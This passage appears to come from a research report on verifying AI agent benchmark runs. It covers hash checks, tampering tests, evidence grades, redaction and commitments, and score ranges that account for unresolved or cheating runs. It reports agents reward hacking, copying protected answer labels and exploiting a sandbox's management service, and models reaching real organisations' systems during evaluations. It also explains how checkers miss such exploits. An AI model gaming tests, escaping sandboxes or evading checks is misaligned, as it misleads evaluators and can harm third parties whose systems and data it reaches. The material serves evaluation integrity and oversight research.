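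To test the four conditions, Gao took the records of six completed runs and made eight separately edited copies of each, 48 in total. The full rule rejected all 48, while a check that only compared hashes accepted 36.

| Edit | Hash check alone |
|---|---|
| Remove a required file | Caught |
| Replace a file's contents | Caught |
| Name different measuring software or a different model | Missed |
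| Alter the run's registration | Missed |
| Assign a snapshot to the wrong scope | Missed |
| Name a different task specification | Missed |
| Name a different random seed | Missed |
| Assign the raw data to a different run | Missed |

If someone attached the honest run's transcript to the copying run's score, both files would still match their hashes, but together they would describe a run that never took place. Only a check that both files came from the same run would reveal this.

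The 36 out of 48 is not a general error rate for hash checks, because Gao chose the edits. Six of the eight left every file consistent with its hash, so checking hashes alone was bound to miss them. The 48 cases are also the same eight tests repeated on six records. The edits are still a useful list of mistakes for evaluators to try on their own bundles.

A bundle can also have an expiry date. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for grading released versions of agents. A grade applies to one version of the code and lapses with the next release. Grades that rest on runs also lapse when the model behind the agent changes, and anyone reusing a result after twelve months has to assess the agent again. An attestation about a single past run doesn't later become false, but people who use it to choose between current products would need a similar limit.

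### Recomputing results and corrupting the archive

Rerunning the original checker repeats its mistakes. Kadu and colleagues therefore wrote separate programs to recompute their results from the archived evidence. In one study, agents booked a clinic appointment whose location changed after they first saw it. One program recomputed whether the booking was correct and agreed with the original evaluator on all 51 counted runs. Another recomputed whether the run was a valid test and agreed with the evaluator on all 53 attempts.

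The agreement on bookings leaves out one condition, whether the appointment fitted the user's calendar, because the archive didn't hold enough to recompute it. The same team also wrote all the programs, as disclosed in the paper. Comparing separately written programs can reveal a programming error in either one, but they would probably agree on the wrong answer if the team misunderstood a rule or the archive was false.

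To test for such errors, the researchers altered archived runs and checked whether their system detected the changes. For instance, they changed the recorded timing in some runs so that an update appeared to come before the agent had seen the old value. They ran several versions of this test, varying how separate the people or models designing the cases were from the system under test.

In one version, a language model designed the cases after seeing only excerpts from the rules, and the team built them. The system caught 24 of 26 corrupted records, gave no verdict on the other two and accepted all 10 valid ones. In another version, a different model designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. The system caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, accepted 12 as clean and rejected 3 of 16 valid ones.

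The system did worse when its authors had less influence over the test, a good reason to prefer outside tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the cases differed and the second set came from only one archived run per task. Kadu and colleagues also dispute the expected answer in 19 of the outside cases, though they kept the original scoring. Neither version replaces a test by another research team.

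In a further set of cases that the authors built themselves, the system wrongly accepted an insurance run whose record had been cut short. This miss is particularly relevant to boundary attestations because a checker that doesn't detect a missing ending could certify a run whose violation came after the cut. Evaluators should include shortened records among their test cases.

A second checker can be simple. The team wrote one of 143 lines for the clinic task, and it caught 11 of the 12 corruptions it was meant to detect, the same number as the full system. It was much weaker on the outside cases, where simple checks caught only 4 of 39.

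### What outside testing adds

Naik and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim about an agent separately from the claim itself. For example, an agent might have an excellent safeguard that only its documentation mentions, or a mediocre one that outsiders have tested thoroughly. The scheme covers releases rather than single runs, but its scale can help assess how much independence adds to the evidence.

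| Level | Evidence | Credit | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None that anyone could assess | 0.00 | Nothing |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | A definite claim that others can test |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | Evidence that the safeguard exists |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | Evidence that it worked in the reported cases |
| E4 | A published test suite | 0.95 | Anyone can repeat the test |
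| E5a | Tests in the assessor's sandbox | 1.00 | The developer no longer runs the test |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of both | 1.00 | The assessor's own interests and errors matter less |

The credits are uncalibrated conventions, so an E1 claim's credit doesn't mean that it is half as likely to be true as an E5 claim. The two highest levels differ in who checked the claim, but they have the same credit because the credit measures how strongly somebody checked it. Only E5b evidence can earn an agent the highest overall grade.

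E3 is the level at which a dishonest developer has the most to gain. The scheme requires hashes that tie the developer's records to the assessed version of the code, and where possible the assessor repeats a random sample of the tests. Records that fail these checks count only as documentation. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that fabricated records could still earn up to four of the seven grades.

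E4 has no exact counterpart for a single run. Anyone can repeat a published test suite, but that creates new runs. For a past run, the nearest equivalent is a published bundle that anyone can replay. Developers can also tune their agents to pass published tests, so the scheme requires some attack cases that the developer hasn't seen, including at least ten programs that try to break out of the agent's sandbox.

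At E5, an assessor who receives only records that the evaluator selected judges them independently, but the evaluator still controls the evidence. In the scheme's first application, language models graded 30 public agents from their code and documentation. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 grades stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. This suggests that selection can greatly affect the grades. An outside assessor of a run should therefore be able to ask for any record, and the report should list what the assessor received.

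### Openness and confidentiality

The more an evaluator publishes, the easier its claims are to check, but publication can do damage, as it did with the telecom labels.

Transcripts can also contain personal data. In the clinical example from Chatrath and colleagues, an agent searches a patient's medical record, and the saved run includes what it retrieved. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* avoids this problem by using simulated services with no real user data, but that works only while the agent stays inside the simulation. When Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database during an evaluation, the evidence of the breach concerned other people's data.

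Zheng and colleagues publish the commands that the Civilization agent used against the sandbox's management service. Readers can use these commands to verify the exploit, but an attacker could also use them to repeat it on any benchmark with the same sandbox configuration.

Redaction is the simplest remedy. The published version of the telecom binding replaces the public repository's address with a placeholder, and a reader can still understand the rule. But redaction can remove the only entry that shows a violation. Each removed passage should be replaced with a visible marker that gives the reason for the removal and a hash of the original, so an auditor with the full record can confirm what was there. The checker should run on the full bundle, since a redacted one might lack something the checker needs.

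Naik and colleagues plan to change their scheme to distinguish evidence that the judges never saw from evidence that isn't in the release. A redacted bundle needs the same distinction, because "we have the network log but can't publish it" and "we kept no network log" support different conclusions.

Under restricted access, a named auditor sees everything and publishes only the findings, much as METR did at OpenAI. This protects the data better than redaction and lets the auditor follow up on anything suspicious, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. The published findings should at least identify who paid for the audit, who chose the records and who could veto parts of the report.

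An evaluator can also commit to hidden data without revealing it. Before the run, it computes

$$c = H(n \,\|\, L),$$

where $L$ is the file of answer labels, $n$ is a long random number, and $H$ and $\|$ mean the same as in the hash chain. It publishes $c$ and keeps $n$ and $L$ secret. Later it gives both to an auditor, or to everyone once the task has retired, and they can confirm that the labels haven't changed since the run. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, anyone could recover a short set of labels by trying every possibility.

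For the copying run, a commitment would let an auditor show that the file the agent downloaded was identical to the protected labels without publishing either file. The comparison would fail if the downloaded copy differed by even one character, so a mismatch wouldn't clear the agent. The commitment also can't show that the labels were correct or that nobody had leaked them. Trusted hardware could run the checker on the hidden data and release only a signed verdict, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

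These options work well together. An evaluator could publish the versions, boundary, verdict, known gaps and hashes immediately, give an auditor the full bundle, and release the answers when it retires the task. It shouldn't treat a withheld record as one that outsiders have checked.

### What it costs

Zheng and colleagues report that BenchShield's structural checks take under two minutes per run. Checking 1,000 runs would therefore take at most about 33 hours on one machine, and less if several machines share the work. The semantic audit costs $5 to $10 per run, or $5,000 to $10,000 for 1,000 runs.

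An evaluator could save money by auditing only the runs that passed. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.4% pass rate on Terminal-Bench 3, the cost would fall to between $1,720 and $3,440, but the audit would miss violations in failed runs. A better compromise is to run the structural check on every run, then audit all the passing runs and a random sample of the failed ones.

An evaluator might also be able to reuse some of the work across runs of the same task. The most expensive of BenchShield's six auditors reads the task package, which is the same for every run. Reusing that auditor's answer would bring the total below these figures, which treat each run separately.

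The figures do not include people's time. If BenchShield returned Inconclusive as often as it did in its test, 125 of 1,000 runs would need further investigation or go without an attestation. The actual number could be quite different, because the test contained many more exploits than an ordinary benchmark would. People also have to review the bindings, store the bundles and answer disputes from developers.

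### Audit requirements and single runs

General rules on AI risk mostly apply at a higher level than the individual run. Naik and colleagues compared existing frameworks, including the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. They classify all of these as covering principles, processes and risk management, and none as scoring an individual agent. The comparison is about scoring, so the rules may still require logs. But logs are only part of an evidence bundle, and a duty to keep them wouldn't necessarily require a boundary fixed before the run, the test inputs or the version of the checker.

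The closest precedent in their comparison comes from software security. Under SLSA, a scheme for protecting the software supply chain, software producers provide signed evidence of how a particular piece of software was built, with stronger evidence required at higher levels. Like an evaluation run, a build is a single event with known inputs, a defined process and an output that others rely on. A rule for evaluations could similarly require a bundle of evidence for every run that contributes to a published score.

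The same question applies to a laboratory's promise to host outside evaluators. Evaluators working inside the laboratory can ask for records, but they can't recheck a run if nobody kept its network log or noted which version of the task it used. To support attestations, the promise would have to specify which runs produce a bundle and how long the laboratory keeps it. It would also have to let the evaluators choose runs themselves and publish verdicts the laboratory dislikes.

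## From verdicts on runs to a benchmark score

Most readers of a benchmark see the headline percentage but don't open the evidence bundle, so verdicts on single runs reach them only by changing that number. A pass rate counts every run as a pass or a fail. Run-level evidence adds a third group, runs whose records don't show whether the agent stayed within the boundary, and a single percentage can't report that group separately.

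### A range instead of one number

Take $N$ finished runs. Let $n_+$ be the passes that the evidence supports, $n_-$ the runs that failed or broke the boundary, and $n_?$ the unresolved ones. The share of legitimate passes is lowest if none of the unresolved runs was legitimate and highest if all of them were:

$$\left[\frac{n_+}{N},\ \frac{n_+ + n_?}{N}\right].$$

The following numbers are invented. An agent makes 100 runs and the tests pass 70 of them.

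| Result (invented) | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed, and the evidence supports the pass | 50 |
| Passed, but the agent broke the boundary | 8 |
| Passed, and the records don't settle how | 12 |
| Failed | 30 |

The headline score of 70% is above the supported range of 50 to 62% because even the upper end leaves out the eight violations.

This range describes how often the agent passed within its boundary, not how often it could have. In some of the eight runs with violations, the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. As a measure of skill, all eight are therefore unresolved too, and the upper end of the range returns to 70%.

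Gao, who uses the range in AgentEval, derives it by writing the true rate as

$$\frac{n_+ + \sum_{i \in U} Y_i}{N},$$

where $U$ is the set of unresolved runs and $Y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ was in fact a legitimate pass and 0 if it wasn't. The sum can't be less than zero or more than $n_?$. The derivation needs no assumption about why some runs lack evidence, but it does need two others.

The range assumes that the settled labels are right. If one of the eight violations in the example is a false accusation, the true rate could be 63%, which is outside the range. The range also assumes that each unresolved run has a definite answer that better evidence would reveal. In five of Gao's 30 completed runs, an agent asked for information it needed before creating a document and got no trusted reply. The formula gives 76.7 to 93.3% for the 30 runs, but Gao warns that these endpoints aren't possible success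 rates, because the task didn't fully define success without a reply. Similarly, if a task's rules don't cover looking up a published solution, nobody can tell from a log whether an agent that did so broke them.

The evaluator also has to state what $N$ includes. Gao left two interrupted runs out of $N$. Counting them as unresolved would have widened the range to 71.9–93.8%.

Unlike a confidence interval, the range describes only the runs that took place and has no probability attached to it. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, so it narrows as the sample grows. With 10,000 runs instead of 100, the sampling error on a rate near 50% would shrink from about 10 percentage points either way to about 1. But if 12% of the runs were still unresolved, the range would still be 12 points wide, and only better records could narrow it. An evaluator who wants to predict future runs has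 to allow for both sampling error and unresolved runs. In the invented example, adding a 95% sampling margin at each end of the range gives roughly 40 to 71%, if the runs are independent.

### What Gao and Zhou found

Gao describes such bounds as an established tool and cites *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (Gao and Zhou, 2026) for their use with agent benchmarks. (The two Gaos are different people.) Gao and Zhou studied five benchmarks without changing their tasks, agents or scoring programs. For each case, they wrote a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success and checked whether the stored records supported the claim of success, contradicted it or left it open.

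| Benchmark | Reported score | Supported range | Unresolved | Conflicts with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9 to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| tau3-retail (shop service) | 77.0% | 70.7 to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| AppWorld (app interfaces) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0 |
| AgentDojo (tasks with planted attacks) | 80.7% | 63.7 to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 2 |

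Better logging would help AndroidWorld, where many records don't show the state of the phone after the agent finished, so the range is 50 points wide. The reported 61.0% may be correct, but the records establish only 15.9%. The upper end is above the reported score because some of the recorded failures are also unresolved, a possibility the invented example didn't include. Tau3-retail needs a better scoring rule instead. Almost every record is clear, but the whole range lies about six points below the reported score because the scoring could accept runs in which a required action had failed.

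The AppWorld result shows that a score range can narrow to a single value when the records are good. The figures describe only the cases sampled, which were 100 from each benchmark except AndroidWorld, where cost limited the sample to 41.

These ranges describe outcomes. Gao and Zhou ask whether the claimed result occurred, which Luo and Peng separate from whether information about the answer produced it. The copied telecom clusters would pass an outcome check because the file exists and its contents are correct. To use the formula for boundary claims, an evaluator has to count in $n_+$ only passes with evidence for both the result and the agent's conduct.

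### Passes on tasks with an exposed route

Three of BenchShield's verdicts fit the formula easily. A pass with the verdict Checked is supported if the review of meaning raises no objection, a pass with AgentViolation is not supported, and a pass with Inconclusive is unresolved. VectorExposed is harder to classify because it means a forbidden route existed but the records contain no sign that the agent took it.

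Under the coding rules that Shao and colleagues use for HackDetect, an unused exposure doesn't inflate the score, which suggests counting the pass. That is right if the agent didn't use the exposure, but finding no sign of use doesn't prove that it didn't. A sensible test is whether using the exposure would have left a trace in the records the evaluator kept. For the telecom task, a complete network log from the host would show any contact with the public repository, so a pass can count as supported if the log shows none. If the evaluator has only the text of the agent's commands, the pass should be marked unresolved.

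The choice can change the range considerably. If 20 of the 50 supported passes in the invented example came from exposed tasks without such a log, the range would become 30 to 62%. Readers may reasonably disagree about the rule, so the evaluator should publish the number of these passes separately.

The reliability of a VectorExposed pass also depends on how often the agent cheats. The attribution test by Zheng and colleagues gave this verdict to 2 of 60 exploits and 37 of 50 honest runs on exposed tasks. At those rates, if an agent exploits one exposed task in ten, about 0.5% of its VectorExposed runs are missed exploits. If it exploits three in four, about 12% are missed exploits.

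### Why dropping unresolved runs is risky

An evaluator could avoid the range by leaving out the unresolved runs and reporting

$$\hat p_{\text{dec}} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

In the invented example this is 50 out of 88, or 56.8%. Gao reports this ratio together with coverage, the share of runs that received a definite label, here 88%. Without the coverage figure, a reader can't tell that some runs were left out. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores how agents conduct research, counts it against an agent as manipulation if the agent similarly reports a score on part of a test as the score on the whole.

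The ratio is a fair estimate only if the unresolved runs resemble the others, and there are reasons to expect they don't. BenchShield abstained on none of the 34 honest runs on safe tasks, 10 of the 50 honest runs on exposed tasks, and 8 of the 60 exploits. The researchers produced these groups in different ways, which may explain some of the difference. An agent that writes long programs will also leave more commands that a parser can't read than an agent that works in small steps.

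Suppose two models each make 100 runs and each earn 60 legitimate passes. The evaluator can resolve every run from Model A's records, so A scores 60%. Model B also exploits 20 tasks through commands that the checker can't interpret, so those runs are unresolved. If the evaluator drops them, B scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, and leads by 15 points because the checker couldn't interpret its cheating. Reporting ranges instead, exactly 60% for A and 60 to 80% for B, avoids giving B this lead. Dropping unresolved runs would also give developers a reason to prefer agents that leave poor records.

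Treating every unresolved run as a failure removes that incentive but penalizes honest agents for gaps in the evaluator's logging. It is better to publish two scores, one counting unresolved runs as failures and the other counting them as passes. One model's lead over another is then secure on these runs only if its lower score is above the other's higher score.

Such a comparison is fair only if the evaluator kept the same kinds of record for both models. In Dong and colleagues' audit of computer-use agents, removing screenshots changed many verdicts, so a model with less complete logs could look worse, or its verdicts could be less certain, for reasons unrelated to its conduct. They also note that the same model can look competent with one set of supporting software and helpless with another, and advise that benchmarks fix and disclose their software versions.

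### What zero failures can show

The range depends on the checker's labels being right, and the best-sounding evidence for BenchShield is that none of the 60 exploits in its test received Checked. Zero errors in 60 trials doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

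$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

Even on favourable assumptions, the clean test result is compatible with BenchShield certifying almost one exploit in 20. At any higher error rate, the chance of a clean result would have been below 5%.

The calculation assumes that the 60 exploits are independent. Seven came from ClawsBench's closely related tasks, so a blind spot that affected one would probably affect several. The Terminal-Bench 3 part of the collection has 151 task entries but only 58 distinct original tasks, so some of its 38 exploits may be near-copies too. If the 60 were equivalent to only 30 independent trials, the limit would rise to 9.5%.

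It also assumes, more doubtfully, that the replayed exploits are representative of those the checker will meet. Zheng and colleagues replayed exploits already in their collection. A new agent may find a route that isn't in the collection, and an agent that knows how the checker works may look for one. The collection gives a reason to expect this. About a fifth of the notes on episodes that fitted none of the annotators' categories describe the same weakness, in which the tests load the agent's file in a way that lets the file run code. The researchers had no category for it until the agents had used it repeatedly. Results on 60 known exploits therefore can't set a limit on the checker's error rate for unknown ones.

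A zero error rate is also easier to achieve here than it sounds, because the two exploits that BenchShield missed received the verdict VectorExposed instead of Checked. An evaluator who counts VectorExposed passes as supported therefore has an error rate of 2 in 60, with a 95% upper limit, calculated the same way, of about 10%.

### When only the ranking matters

Many people use benchmarks only to learn which model is better, and they may object that they don't need evidence about each run. If every model's score is inflated, the order could still be right. To see when this holds, write each model's headline score as $s + v$, where $s$ is the share of legitimate passes and $v$ the share of passes obtained through violations. The gap between models A and B is then

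$$h_A - h_B = (s_A - s_B) + (v_A - v_B).$$

The order of the two models is safe if $v$ is the same for both, or too small to outweigh the difference in legitimate passes.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes a case where violations seem to have been rare. The developers found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks they used were vulnerable, either because the task images included old project history containing the solution or because an agent could find a solution on the web. They removed the history, then checked all their evaluation runs with a language-model judge and human review, and found no significant reward hacking. The judge checked for those specific strategies, so other kinds of cheating could have escaped it. Even so, a check like this gives readers much better grounds for trusting a ranking.

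Violation rates often differ widely between models, however. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks with planted shortcuts, the reward hacking rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5. An instruction to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalise lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks, but for a ranking the difference between models matters more than the rates themselves.

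The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 leads Fable 5.1 49 passes to 36, but trails 13 to 32 when passes that involved violations are excluded. Fable 5.1 therefore passed more tasks legitimately, but it may not be the more capable model. It solved, without violations, at least 20 of the tasks on which Fable 5 cheated, so Fable 5 might have been able to solve some of them legitimately too.

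The order of the leading agents may be unreliable even without cheating. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that the score gaps between adjacent agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered these agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. They recommend replacing pass or fail with graded scores, which would separate close competitors better. A copied solution would still earn a high grade, however.

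The objection is right that a ranking doesn't require an audit of every run, since a random sample can be enough. If careful review of 100 randomly chosen passes from a model finds no violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3% of its passes, or about two points on a score of 70%, provided that the reviewers would have recognised a violation. A lead much larger than that is unlikely to result from cheating. But somebody still has to examine runs from each model, because the headline scores can't show whether violations are rare or equally common across models.

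A ranking is also of little use to anyone concerned with containment. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, which is too few to change any model's rank, but those six runs reached the systems of real organisations.
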